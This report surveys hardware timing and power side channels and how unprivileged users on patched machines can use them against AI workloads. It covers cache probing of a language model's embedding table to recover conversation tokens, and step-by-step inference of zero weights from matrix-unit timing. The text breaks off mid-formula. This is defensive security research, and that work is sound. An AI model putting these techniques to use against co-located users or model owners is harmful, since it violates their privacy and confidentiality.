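# Hardware timing channels that ordinary users can still exploit against AI workloads on patched machines

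## What is a hardware timing channel, and what can an ordinary user measure?

A hardware timing channel lets one program learn about another by timing its own operations. Two programs on one computer usually share parts of the processor, such as caches (small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data). What one program leaves in a shared part makes the other's next step slightly faster or slower. Engineers call these parts, which also include predictors and power controls, the microarchitecture. Programs do not see them directly. Operating systems stop one user from reading another's memory, but they let every user read a clock, so an ordinary user can measure how long their own program's operations take.

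Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used such a channel to read conversations with a language model on a desktop PC. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token's row in the embedding table, a large table stored in the model's file on disk. When two programs open the same file in the usual way, the operating system keeps one copy in memory for both, so a spy program that opens the model's file reads the same physical memory as the model. The spy clears the rows from the processor's cache, which it shares with the model, waits, and then times a short read from each row. Most reads are slow, but a fast one means the row is back in the cache, most likely because the model just used it to process a token in the conversation. The spy had no administrator rights and never contacted the model. The models included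 Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

None of this broke the operating system's rules. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, in the Linux kernel documentation, guarantees that users can keep their files and memory private from one another. For hardware leaks, it offers only "best-effort measures", which make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection.

### Timing a cache

Main memory is slow compared with a processor core, so chips keep recently used data close by, in several layers of cache. Yarom and Falkner's 2013 paper *FLUSH+RELOAD*, which named a now standard technique, describes the caches in one Intel desktop chip, the Core i5-3470. Each of its four cores has a private first-level (L1) cache, with 32 kilobytes for data and 32 for instructions, and a private second-level (L2) cache of 256 kilobytes. All four cores share a last-level (L3) cache of 6 megabytes. Data moves in lines of 64 bytes.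 Each line's address assigns it to one set, which in the L3 cache has 12 slots. When all 12 are full, a new line replaces an old one.

A spy program and its victim are co-located when they run on the same physical hardware, and what they share depends on where on that hardware they run. Programs on different cores of one chip share the last-level cache and main memory. Programs on the same core also share the L1 and L2 caches, the unit that stores recent address translations, and the vector arithmetic units, according to the *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020). They may take turns on the core or run at the same time through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which one physical core runs two threads. SMT is common, and Linux leaves it on by default, although many attacks between such threads stop only when it is off, according to the kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls*.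 *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) puts the performance loss from turning SMT off at 25 to 35 per cent.

The spy in the opening case used Flush+Reload, which needs memory that both programs can read. The attacker flushes one line of that memory from all the caches, waits, and then times how long it takes to reload it. On the i5-3470, a read from the L1 cache took 44 cycles (a cycle is one tick of the processor's clock, about a third of a nanosecond at 3 GHz), including the time taken by the measurement itself. More than 98 per cent of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took less than 200. If a victim on another core reads the line, it is loaded into the shared L3 cache, where a read takes 22 to 39 cycles longer than from L1. So the attacker should see roughly 66 to 83 cycles if the victim touched the line and about 280 if it did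 not. Yarom and Falkner set the threshold at 120 cycles.

Each measurement gives a yes-or-no answer about 64 bytes of memory, and repeated measurements can reveal a secret key. The encryption program that Yarom and Falkner attacked ran an extra multiplication for every 1 bit in its key. By detecting when the multiplication code ran, they recovered an average of 96.7 per cent of the key's bits from a single signature or decryption, even between two virtual machines, though the machines were otherwise idle.

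In practice, the attacker misses a read by the victim if it coincides with the attacker's own reload. Processors also fetch data before any program has asked for it, which looks the same as a read by the victim. On a 13th-generation Intel chip, Gao and colleagues at first counted more than 5.6 million false hits a second. The standard method was useless on that chip until they found the prefetcher responsible and changed how they probed.

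Prime+Probe does not need shared memory. This matters in a cloud because, as Liu, Yarom and colleagues noted in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical* (2015), vendors of virtualisation software advise against sharing memory between customers' machines. The attacker fills one cache set with its own data (prime), waits, and then times a second read of the same data (probe). Liu and colleagues give round figures of 40 cycles for a read from the last-level cache and at least 150 for one from main memory. With these figures, reading a set of 12 slots takes about 480 cycles if nobody has disturbed it. If the victim has loaded one line into the set, pushing out one of the attacker's, the total rises to at least 590 (11 × 40 + 150).

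This method locates the victim's memory accesses less precisely than Flush+Reload does. A 6-megabyte cache of this kind has 8,192 sets, so on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, about 32,000 different lines map to each set, and the attacker learns only that the victim touched one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore scanned the cache one set at a time for the timing pattern of the encryption routine, then monitored only the sets that showed it.

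These figures come from chips more than ten years old, and server processors have changed since. Liu and colleagues relied on a design in which the last-level cache holds a copy of everything in the private caches, so evicting a line from it also removes that line from the private caches. Intel's Xeon server chips dropped that design with the Skylake-SP generation and now track the private caches in a separate directory, as *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) explains. The redesign made Prime+Probe more laborious but did not end it. The same paper works out the cache layout of the newer Sapphire Rapids Xeons and finds sets of conflicting addresses 36 per cent faster than earlier methods did. *A Look into Intel Xeon 6's Memory*, from Chips and Cheese, gives access times of 5 cycles for the L1 cache, 16 for the L2 and about 130 for the L3, so Yarom and Falkner's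 120-cycle threshold would mistake a hit in that L3 cache for a miss. An attacker therefore has to recalibrate for each kind of machine.

Caches are the best-studied source of timing channels, but any part of the chip can create one if its speed depends on its recent activity. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari et al., 2025) timed the matrix-multiplication unit inside recent Xeon cores and found that a single instruction could take up to 20,000 cycles longer after the unit had been idle, a delay about seventy times as long as the slow memory read above.

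### Side channels and covert channels

All these examples are side channels, in which the victim unintentionally leaks information through a by-product of its computation, such as timing, rather than through its output. A covert channel uses the same physical effect, but the sender transmits information deliberately. For instance, two programs that have no permission to communicate can agree that a fast read means 1 and a slow read means 0.

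Researchers like to measure covert channels because the result is a single number. Gruss and Czerny (2025), in *Side-Channel Security*, a lecture course at Graz University of Technology, list published cache channels that run from 362 kilobits a second for one form of Prime+Probe to 3,968 for a relative of Flush+Reload that times the flush itself. Errors reduce the useful rate. If C is the raw speed and p the share of bits that arrive wrong, the true capacity is

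T = C × (1 + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + p log₂ p).

The fastest channel on the list still carries 3,690 kilobits a second with 0.84 per cent of its bits wrong. If half of them were wrong, it would carry no information, because the receiver could do just as well by guessing.

A covert channel's speed is a rough ceiling on how fast somecould steal a model or a conversation. A victim program does not repeat itself, keep time with the receiver or correct errors, and it touches the interesting address amid much other work. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviewed 83 attack papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 59 reported the raw speed of a covert channel, while 30 of the 81 papers where the question applied did not evaluate how the attack stood up to noise. Covert-channel speed is more useful to a defender, because if a program built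 to leak cannot get a signal through, a victim that leaks by accident cannot either. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) relies on this reasoning.

### Transient execution

The attacks described so far reveal where a victim's data lies and when the victim used it. Transient execution attacks can reveal the data itself. A processor predicts which way a program will branch, continues on that path, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. *Security and Confidentiality on Shared Computational Resources* (Bruhns, 2026) describes how the Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 exploited this. Before discarding the work, the processor reads a secret byte that the program has no right to read, then loads one of 256 memory locations, chosen by the byte's value. The processor cancels the results, but the loaded line stays in the cache. The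 attacker times access to all 256 locations, and the fastest one reveals the byte's value. The attack combines an illicit read with a timing channel that carries the result out, and fixing one does not fix the other. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a family of attacks published in 2019 that pick up leftover data from a processor's internal buffers, combines the same two parts.

### Four attackers

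How much a timing channel matters depends on who is measuring it. The weakest attacker is a remote user of a model's API, the interface through which customers send prompts and receive answers. A remote user runs no code on the machine and can time only whole replies, including network delays. The NetSpectre attack showed that microarchitectural leaks can cross a network in principle, but at an extremely low rate, and Kalyanapu and colleagues report that it failed on a real production network because of noise. A remote user can still choose what the model works on, which helps an attacker who also has a program running alongside the model.

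An ordinary process on the same machine is in a far better position to measure timing. It might be another user's job on a shared server, or a desktop application or editor plug-in with a hidden function. Without special permission, it can read a precise clock, flush cache lines it is allowed to read, and ask to run on a particular core. It also shares files and program libraries with its victim, so it can use Flush+Reload.

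A tenant who rents a virtual machine in a cloud has root, meaning full administrator rights, inside that machine but not outside it. Root lets the tenant run any operating system and arrange memory in large blocks, which makes it easier to aim Prime+Probe at one cache set. But the tenant normally shares no files with the neighbours, which is a disadvantage compared with a local process. The tenant must also be running on the same hardware as the victim.

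The host's administrator has more privileges than all of these and can read an ordinary program's memory directly. Timing is useful to the administrator only when the victim runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that protects a program or virtual machine even from the owner of the host. Unlike a tenant, the administrator can make a victim repeat the same few instructions until a faint signal becomes clear. The Linux kernel documentation on confidential computing describes treating the administrator as an attacker as a departure from the traditional threat model, in which the attackers were programs in user space and a limited set of outsiders.

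The low-privilege, or unprivileged, attackers are the local process and the cloud tenant, which can run their own code but have no administrator rights on the host. A remote user has even less access, so any attack that works remotely is also available to the local process and the cloud tenant. Attacks that require administrator rights on the host do not count as low-privilege. This report also excludes physical probes (power meters and antennas for electromagnetic emissions), because they require physical access to the machine, and network traffic analysis, because it doesn't require shared hardware.

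### Where a language model touches shared hardware

A request to a language model passes through several stages that run in different places. First, a tokenizer on the CPU, the computer's main processor, splits the prompt into tokens and gives each one a number. The software then looks up each number in the embedding table. Gao and colleagues note that the mainstream software for running models locally does this lookup on the CPU by default, even when a graphics processor (GPU) does the rest.

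Most of the remaining work is matrix multiplication. It usually runs on a GPU, but some services use recent Xeons, which have a matrix unit in every core that Intel calls Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). In a plain model, the sequence of multiplications is much the same whatever the prompt is about, so their timing should reveal more about the model's size and shape than about the conversation. A mixture-of-experts model is less regular because it routes each token to only some of its sub-networks, called experts, depending on the token. The input can therefore affect which weights the machine reads and how long a matrix unit stands idle. Kalyanapu and colleagues found code with this dependence on input in several widely used libraries, including two that run the Mixtral model.

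When a GPU does the multiplying, the CPU launches a long series of small GPU programs, called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), whose order and length follow from the model's design. Another user of the same GPU may notice them as delays in their own work. *PolicySniff* (2026), which uses a shared GPU to infer the internal state of AI agents, cites earlier attacks that exploit how GPUs divide their time and switch between programs. A GPU's memory traffic can also leak information. On Apple's M1 chip, the CPU and GPU share a cache, and in *SLAC* (2026) a program on the CPU used it to recover input keywords and output tokens from TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, both small models with roughly a billion parameters or fewer.

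Finally, each token number the model produces has to become text again. This takes one table lookup per token, on the CPU, wherever the weights are stored. Weiss and colleagues attacked this step for that reason, and because every model needs it. They object that earlier attacks, including Gao and colleagues', require the spy and victim to share data that is often not shared in standard installations.

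Prompts and answers also leave different traces. The model processes the whole prompt as a batch (the prefill phase), so its tokens reach the cache almost together and their order is lost. It writes the answer one token at a time (the decode phase), so the trace preserves their order. Decoding is also slow enough for a spy to check many addresses between tokens. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, produced a token about every hundredth of a second. That is about 58 million cycles at the chip's top speed of 5.8 GHz, while a slow memory read takes a few hundred.

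## What do the standard patches close, and what do they leave open?

Some of the standard patches against hardware leaks clear or divide the hardware that two programs share, so that one program can no longer find traces of the other there. The others leave the hardware unchanged and block one way of measuring it, which works only until somebody finds another way to measure the same effect. Researchers have repeatedly found new ways to measure power consumption since 2020.

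Most of the patches deal with transient execution. The Linux kernel documentation lists 18 processor flaws that the kernel can mitigate, and all of them involve transient execution. The list does not include Flush+Reload, Prime+Probe or power consumption. A computer can therefore have every listed mitigation switched on and still be vulnerable to Gao and colleagues' attack on a local language model.

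Administrators can also turn mitigations off to regain speed. Kaplan (2025), in *Documentation/x86*, described new settings that group mitigations by type of attack, such as a user's program attacking the kernel or one virtual machine attacking another. The documentation suggests that a single-user system with no untrusted programs could turn off the mitigations that protect the kernel from user programs. Many single-user desktops would not meet that condition, because they run plug-ins that nobody has checked.

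### What each patch removes

Buffer clearing is the main patch against MDS. A processor passes data through small internal buffers when loading and storing it. When a load fails, it may briefly receive whatever a buffer still holds, which can be another program's data. The processor then cancels the load, but the attacker's code has already left a trace of the value in the cache, as in Spectre and Meltdown. The Linux kernel documentation's *MDS* explains that the attacker cannot choose an address to read and has to collect whatever passes through. The patched kernel clears the buffers with the VERW instruction each time it returns to a user's program or starts a virtual machine. VERW was obsolete and otherwise unused, and Intel gave it this extra function through a microcode update (an update to the processor's internal program).

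Clearing the buffers protects programs that take turns on a core, but two SMT threads use the buffers at the same time, so one can sample the other's data before any switch. On most affected chips, full protection also requires turning off SMT, which Linux leaves on. A cloud tenant cannot easily check the setting, because a kernel inside a virtual machine reports the host's SMT state as unknown.

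Newer chips no longer forward leftover data in this way. *Collide+Power* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2023) reports that AMD's processors never had the flaw and that Intel fixed it in its ninth-generation Core chips. The fix also works between SMT threads, but those threads still share buffers and caches. *Colliding Worlds* (Kogler, 2024) argues that this sharing still leaks data through power consumption, even on fixed chips.

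L1 cache flushing addresses a related flaw, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), which lets a virtual machine read data in its core's L1 data cache. The host empties that cache before it runs the virtual machine. This slows the virtual machine, which must then reload its own data, and Linux offers a conditional mode that skips some of the flushes. Flushing does not protect against a sibling thread, which brings new data into the same cache while the attacker runs. It also does not clear the L3 cache, where Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe work between cores. A program can have Linux flush the L1 cache whenever the program stops running, but only if it stays on cores without SMT. If it moves to a core with SMT, the kernel sends it an error signal that normally ends the program.

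Branch-predictor barriers are a defense against the second variant of Spectre. A processor records earlier branches and uses the record to predict later ones. In this attack, the attacker's program fills the record with misleading entries, so that the victim briefly runs the wrong code. A barrier between the two programs stops the old entries from influencing the victim's indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. It does not stop the first variant of Spectre, in which the attacker's inputs cause the victim to mispredict one of its own yes-or-no branches, and it does not clear the data caches.

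With core scheduling, the administrator sorts programs into groups that trust one another, and the kernel lets only members of the same group share a core. If no other member is waiting to run, the kernel leaves the core's second thread idle. According to *Core Scheduling* in the Linux kernel documentation, until the administrator defines groups, the kernel treats all programs as trusted, so the feature has no effect. Even with groups defined, programs from different groups may briefly overlap while a message travels from one core to another. *Core scheduling* (Corbet, 2019) reports that the kernel developer Peter Zijlstra called his own design "expensive and nasty". The feature stops only some attacks between sibling threads, and a later section describes combined attacks that get past both core scheduling and L1 flushing.

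Disabling SMT closes all the channels that depend on two threads running on one core at the same time. Programs on different cores still share the L3 cache, main memory and the chip's power supply. Programs that take turns on one core still need the clearing and flushing described above.

Cache partitioning reserves part of a cache for each program or virtual machine. This blocks Prime+Probe, which detects when one program pushes another's lines out of the cache. Flush+Reload may still work if the programs share one copy of a file in memory, so the system also has to prevent that sharing. No form of partitioning hides power consumption. Even when Lipp, Kogler and colleagues marked the victim's memory as uncacheable in *PLATYPUS* (2020), so that it left no cache traces, they could still follow the victim's activity through energy readings.

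Browsers give web pages coarser timers, which make short delays harder to detect, but an ordinary program can usually still read the processor's cycle counter. At 3 GHz, a clock that ticks once a microsecond advances only every 3,000 cycles, too slowly to distinguish a single cache hit from a miss that takes about 200 cycles longer. It would still detect longer delays, such as the nearly 7 microseconds an idle AMX unit can take to wake. Attackers can also measure for hours, and some channels need no clock.

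The patches for RAPL, Intel's energy-reporting interface, restrict who can read it and add noise to the readings. They do not change how much power the processor uses.

| Patch | Channel closed | Channel left |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer clearing | MDS between programs that take turns on a core | MDS from a sibling SMT thread; cache timing |
| Silicon fix for MDS | Forwarding of leftover buffer data, also between SMT threads | Cache timing; power differences caused by data in shared buffers and caches |
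| L1 cache flush | L1TF reads of data left in the L1 cache | Data brought in by a sibling thread; timing of the L3 cache |
| Branch-predictor barrier | Misleading the next program's indirect branches | Spectre through the victim's own yes-or-no branches; cache timing |
| Core scheduling | Most simultaneous use of a core by different groups | Brief overlaps; L3 cache and power |
| Disabling SMT | All simultaneous use of a core | L3 cache, memory and power; leftovers between turns |
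| Cache partitioning | Prime+Probe in the divided cache | Power and undivided parts of the chip |
| Coarser timers | Direct timing of single cache reads | Long delays, repeated measurement, channels without a clock |
| RAPL for administrators only | Energy readings by ordinary users | Power inferred from run time or scheduling |
| RAPL noise | Accurate RAPL readings by an administrator | Power inferred from run time or scheduling; unfiltered readings elsewhere |

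### Reading power from software

The last two rows of the table concern power, the channel whose cause the patches have done least to fix. The power attacks described here targeted encryption keys, test values and web pages. None targeted a machine-learning model, so they are evidence of what the hardware leaks but not of what an attacker has taken from an AI system.

A processor's power consumption depends on its data because its circuits use energy when a bit switches between 0 and 1. The power used for switching is

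P = α × C × V² × f,

where α is the probability that a bit switches, C the electrical capacitance of the circuit, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. The data affects α. Attackers had long measured such differences on smart cards with probes and oscilloscopes. Lipp and colleagues did it on Intel desktops, laptops and servers with nothing but software.

The attack used RAPL, a set of energy counters that Linux had let any logged-in user read since 2013. The counter for the processor's cores updated every 50 microseconds, which is far too slow to observe a single instruction. But the attacker could make the victim repeat an encryption many times with different inputs and look for a correlation between the inputs and the energy used. An attacker without administrator rights recovered AES encryption keys this way from the Linux kernel and from an enclave in SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs.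 It took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions. The attacker and victim did not need to share a core. Two cooperating programs on different cores could also send each other 18.7 bits a second through the energy counter, without using a clock.

On one of the nine processors that Lipp and colleagues tested, the energy readings did not reveal differences in data. That processor came from an older generation that estimates energy use from activity instead of measuring it. The data must have affected its actual power use too, but the estimate did not include the effect.

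Linux responded in version 5.10 by letting only the administrator read the counters. Intel's guidance, *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*, supports this and notes that unprivileged programs have no explicit need for them. The restriction could not protect SGX, which is meant to withstand even the administrator, so Intel also altered the reported values. Its first filter, in 2020, replaced the measurement with an estimate that could be off by as much as 50 per cent over one second. A 2021 version added random noise and changed how often the values update. The error was then typically under 2 per cent over a second and 5 to 15 per cent over a tenth of a second. In 2024 Intel revised the filter for server chips so that the noise grows with the power consumed, and extended it to another register that still exposed the energy data.

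In Intel's example, a program's energy reading without the filter might be 169 joules for one input and 171 for another. With the filter, the reading for either input may fall anywhere between 165 and 185 joules. The filter is on whenever SGX is on, and system software can enable it separately on chips that support it. Once on, it stays on until the next restart.

The filter does not cover every reading. In *OOPS!*, Mishra, Arya and colleagues found unfiltered energy values on a Sapphire Rapids Xeon through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the server. They used these values to recover a 2048-bit RSA key from SGX and AES keys from TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. The attacker controls untrusted software on the host and can read from the management controller, so an ordinary user or tenant could not carry out the attack. Intel told the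 researchers that attacks through this controller are out of scope for SGX and TDX in current-generation products.

According to Intel's guidance, the processor's own power management still uses the unfiltered values, so its clock speed responds to the true power consumption. An ordinary user can time a program and notice when the clock has slowed.

### From power to run time

Hertzbleed, published in 2022, exploits the effect of data on a processor's clock frequency. When a processor reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its frequency. Processing data that causes more switching uses more power, so the processor may settle at a lower frequency and take longer to run the same program. For example, three billion cycles take 1.000 second at 3.0 GHz and 1.034 seconds at 2.9 GHz, one 100 MHz step lower.

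This undermines constant-time programming, the usual way to protect encryption software from timing attacks. Constant-time code performs the same steps whatever the key, so the key does not affect the number of cycles, but it can still affect the processor's frequency and so how long each cycle takes.

The researchers demonstrated the problem on SIKE, a key-exchange method that was then a candidate for a post-quantum standard. The attacker works out the key one bit at a time, using the bits already known to prepare a message that fills the server's calculation with zeros only if the next bit differs from the one before. Zeros cause little switching in the processor, so it uses less power, runs faster and replies sooner. The attacker only times the replies over the network and runs no code on the server. Recovering a full key took 36 hours.

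SIKE was an unusually good target because one bit of the key changed the power consumption of a long calculation. Mathematicians later broke it by other means, and it is no longer in use. But in 2023 the original group showed that the problem extends to other cryptographic methods, including the widely used ECDSA signatures, and that the CPU's frequency can reveal what a GPU on the same chip is working on.

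Intel listed all its processors as affected by Hertzbleed, and AMD listed several. Neither planned a microcode patch. According to Dark Reading's *'Hertzbleed' Side-Channel Attack Threatens Cryptographic Keys for Servers*, Jerry Bryant of Intel did not consider the attack practical outside a laboratory, though he added that any modern processor with dynamic power management could be affected. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their SIKE software to reject the special messages used in the attack, which made SIKE's key recovery step 5 and 11 per cent slower, respectively. Turning off frequency boost keeps most processors at a fixed speed, but the researchers do not recommend it because it reduces performance, and on some systems the frequency still varies with the data.

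### Data left in shared caches

Hertzbleed depends on what the victim calculates, but Collide+Power can in principle reveal any data the victim loads, whatever the program does with it. When one value replaces another in a cache or buffer, each bit that changes takes energy. If the attacker has filled the space with 1010 and the victim then loads 0101, all four bits change, whereas none would change if the attacker's value were already 0101. The attacker tries many values and measures the power to find the one that matches.

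Kogler and colleagues describe the power used with a guess G and a secret V as

P(G, V) = a × d(G, V) + b × w(G) + c × w(V) + noise,

where d counts the bits that differ and w counts the bits set to 1. The first term is tiny compared with the others. To isolate it, the attacker measures twice, once with G and once with every bit of G inverted, and subtracts. The term for the secret alone disappears, as does noise that stays constant between the two measurements. For values of n bits, this leaves

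a × (2d(G, V) − n) + b × (2w(G) − n).

If all the guesses contain the same number of 1s, the second part is constant, so any remaining change comes from the match between guess and secret. Using such guesses made the signal 8.8 times clearer on average than a simple power measurement.

In the main test, the attacker ran on the sibling SMT thread of a victim that read the same secret in a loop, and the researchers had switched off the processor's prefetchers. The chip was a ninth-generation Core i9, which has the silicon fix for MDS. The attack leaked 4.82 bits an hour, the rate given in the paper's summary, but it relied on reading RAPL, which Linux no longer allows ordinary users to do. With timing alone, the rate fell to 0.68 bits an hour when the researchers lowered the chip's power limit, which requires administrator rights. It was 0.065 bits an hour when they instead kept the other cores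 busy to use up the power budget, which any user can do.

That last figure applies to an unprivileged attacker on a patched machine. At this speed, a 128-bit key would take 82 days to recover, and the victim would have to keep loading it on the neighbouring thread throughout. The attack recovers four bits at a time and gets each group right 95.3 per cent of the time, so it has only about a one-in-five chance of getting all 32 groups right at the first attempt. A second version targets data anywhere in the kernel's memory, even data that no program is using. Using timing alone, it would take about 100 days per bit with a lowered power limit and nearly three years per bit with busy cores.

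These rates make Collide+Power a poor way to steal data today, but it matters because it applies widely. Tests showed a clear signal on 12 of 14 Intel and AMD processors released between 2011 and 2021. The vendors responded with advisories and guidance. Disabling SMT or enabling core scheduling would prevent the version tested on neighbouring threads, though other shared buffers may leak in the same way.

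### From power to scheduling

*Scheduled Disclosure* (Chun, Siu and Paccagnella, 2025) showed that a processor can reveal its power consumption through timing even at a constant frequency, which had seemed safe after Hertzbleed. The paper studied Intel's Meteor Lake processors, which combine fast cores with slower, more efficient ones. Their Thread Director component sends the operating system hints about which cores to use. When the chip reaches its power limit and a core's frequency falls below a threshold (1.5 GHz for the fast cores on one test machine), the hints indicate that some cores should be left idle. Windows 11 follows them and moves the work to the remaining cores. The number of active cores therefore depends on power consumption, and a job spread over fewer cores takes longer.

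Chun and colleagues repeated the attack on SIKE. For each bit of the key, the attacker sent 300 requests at once over a local network and timed how long the server took to answer them all, repeating this 70 times. With default settings, the attack recovered the whole key in 7 hours and 8 minutes, about five times faster than Hertzbleed on older chips. They then capped the frequencies so low that they stayed constant throughout the attack. The attack still worked but took 38 hours and 21 minutes.

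They also built a covert channel that needs neither a timer nor a shared cache. Thread Director sorts programs by the type of instruction they run, and Windows gives the fast cores to those that benefit most. One program can switch between types of instruction to signal a 1 or a 0, while a second program queries Windows for the type of core it is running on. The channel carried up to 16.62 bits a second. It needs two cooperating programs, but a coarser clock would not stop it.

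In another test, a web page in Chrome attacked the computer's integrated GPU. The page displayed a second site inside itself, enlarged one of that site's pixels and applied a series of graphical effects to it. A white pixel made the GPU use more power than a black one. Because the GPU and the CPU share a power budget, Windows stopped using most of the CPU cores sooner when the pixel was white. The page measured this by counting how much work its 20 threads completed in a fifth of a second, which was 2.4 times as much when the pixel was black. It took 7.1 seconds to read each pixel, with 96.3 per cent accuracy.

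The GPU result is this work's closest link to AI, since many laptops run small models on an integrated GPU. Intel has indicated that Thread Director's hints may also depend on the power used by the chip's neural processing unit, which is designed for AI, but Chun and colleagues did not test this. They studied two Meteor Lake mini PCs with Windows 11, reported the covert channel and the attack on SIKE for only one of them, and could not reproduce their attacks on an earlier Raptor Lake chip. They expect similar effects on other systems because Linux is gaining support for Thread Director and AMD is preparing a comparable feature.

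Intel classed the finding as a variant of Hertzbleed. Microsoft rated it moderately severe and, as of April 2025, had not decided whether to act. Google closed the report on the Chrome attack and similar reports, marking them as issues it would not fix. An administrator can switch off Thread Director, but some programs would lose a gain of up to 14 per cent, and the computer would still be vulnerable to Hertzbleed.

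A simpler defence for encryption keys is to replace them often, so that an attacker has too little time to make the many measurements of the same secret that all these attacks need. Kogler and colleagues add that keys should be replaced at fixed times rather than after a set number of uses, because their attack can in principle reach keys that nobody is using. A model's weights cannot be replaced every few days, though at 0.065 bits an hour a single 16-bit weight would take ten days to read. A general solution would have to make power consumption independent of secret data. Remote attacks measure power less finely than physical probes do, so Chun and colleagues suggest that it might be enough to even out the average over a short period, such as a millisecond, but nobody yet knows how to do this for arbitrary programs.

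## Can timing a processor's matrix unit reveal a model's weights?

Timing the matrix unit in an Intel server processor can reveal which of a very small model's weights are zero. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and then multiplies by its input. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found every zero among 64 weights in 50 minutes by sending the model chosen inputs and timing its replies. Their attacker had no administrator rights, and neither buffer clearing nor the restrictions on RAPL affect the method.

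### Tiles, zeros and time

AMX, the matrix unit in recent Xeon cores, has eight storage areas called tiles, each of which holds up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, according to Intel's *Code Sample*. A program cuts its large matrices into pieces that fit in a tile and loads them. A multiplier called TMUL then multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third. With 8-bit integers, one instruction performs up to 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 multiplications.

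TMUL can do 1,024 of these operations per cycle, so a full instruction keeps it busy for 16 cycles. The result takes 52 cycles to emerge, according to the Intel manual figures in Omori (2025), *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*. Omori puts AMX's peak speed at 16 times that of AVX-512, the core's general vector instructions. Intel includes AMX in its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and in Xeon 6.

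Hardware can save work by skipping multiplications by zero, because the result is always zero. Dizani and colleagues timed a program that ran 1,000 AMX multiplications. It took 54,005 cycles on average when the tiles contained no zeros, 45,953 (15 per cent fewer) when half the values were zeros and 38,747 (28 per cent fewer) when all of them were. The difference remained when the researchers turned off Turbo Boost and fixed the processor's frequency, so Hertzbleed's mechanism does not explain it.

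Dizani and colleagues suspect that AMX skips multiplications by zero. Intel had at least considered the idea in its 2020 patent application *Systems and Methods to Skip Inconsequential Matrix Operations*, which describes a processor that detects and skips multiplications that do not affect the result. But a patent application does not show what Intel built, and one of the group's own observations fits this explanation poorly. Zeros have a significant effect only when AMX is "cold", meaning that it has been idle and is still waking up. A unit that skipped zeros should also save time when warm.

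The warm-up after an idle period could account for the whole difference. The gap between no zeros and all zeros is 15,258 cycles over the entire program, less than the 20,000 cycles that a single instruction can take after a long idle period. Dizani and colleagues also found signs that AMX has its own clock. With the processor fixed at 2 GHz, AMX seemed to run at 1 GHz and then 1.3 GHz before reaching full speed, and how long this took depended on the data. Zeros may therefore shorten the warm-up rather than each multiplication. If so, a busy server would keep the unit warm and give an attacker little to measure.

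### From reply times to zero weights

The attacker and the model are separate programs on one server and can run on different cores. The attacker is an ordinary user who can query the model through its API but cannot read its memory. Many earlier attacks on models needed confidence scores, which give the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. Rounding or hiding those scores does not stop THOR, because it uses only the reply time. It does not need a shared cache either. Dizani and colleagues add that running the model inside SGX would not help, because AMX's timing still depends on the data there.

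The attacker needs close control over the numbers that reach the weights. The model in the test had only one layer, so each number in the input went straight to its weights. Someone typing text into a language model lacks that control, because the software first converts each token into a row of the embedding table.

The method assumes that a non-zero input takes longer to process when it meets a non-zero weight, and makes no difference when it meets a zero weight. Dizani and colleagues proceed as follows:

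1. The attacker times one input made up entirely of zeros and another with no zeros. The gap between the two times is used to set a threshold for ignoring small differences.
2. The attacker generates a random mixture of zeros and non-zeros, along with its inverse, in which the zeros and non-zeros change places. The attacker times both, several times over to reduce noise.
3. If the two times differ by more than the threshold, the attacker keeps the slower input, which probably has more of its non-zeros in line with non-zero weights. Otherwise the attacker discards both.
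4. Each weight has two running scores, N and Z. For every input kept, the attacker adds one to a weight's N score if the input was non-zero at that position, or one to its Z score if it was zero.
5. At the end, the attacker divides N by Z for each weight. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the weight is zero, and a ratio well above 1 suggests that it is not.

Suppose a model has four weights, 4, 0, 7 and 2, and takes one extra unit of time for each position where both the input and the weight are non-zero, with no noise. If 1 stands for a non-zero input and 0 for a zero, there are 16 possible inputs, which form eight pairs.

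| Input and its inverse | Time for each | Slower input, which the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1111, 0000 | 3, 0 | 1111 |
| 1110, 0001 | 2, 1 | 1110 |
| 1101, 0010 | 2, 1 | 1101 |
| 1100, 0011 | 1, 2 | 0011 |
| 1011, 0100 | 3, 0 | 1011 |
| 1010, 0101 | 2, 1 | 1010 |
| 1001, 0110 | 2, 1 | 1001 |
| 1000, 0111 | 1, 2 | 0111 |

In the last column, the first position is 1 in six inputs and 0 in two, so the first weight's ratio is 6/2 = 3. The third and fourth weights also have a ratio of 3. The second position is 1 in four inputs and 0 in four, so the second weight's ratio is 1, which correctly identifies it as zero. The weights 4, 7 and 2 all have the same ratio, so the attacker learns nothing about their size.

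The ratios are harder to tell apart with 64 weights because each weight has less influence on the total time. If 63 of the 64 were non-zero and the attacker kept the slower input from every pair, a non-zero weight's expected ratio would be only about 1.22, even without noise. The attacker would need many more inputs to distinguish that ratio from 1. A higher threshold makes the ratios easier to tell apart but discards more measurements.

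After 5 minutes the attack had classified 60 per cent of the weights correctly, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. It reached 100 per cent after 50 minutes. Dizani and colleagues count this as 64 bits in 50 minutes, or 76.8 bits an hour. But a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If a share p of the weights is zero, each answer carries

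H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

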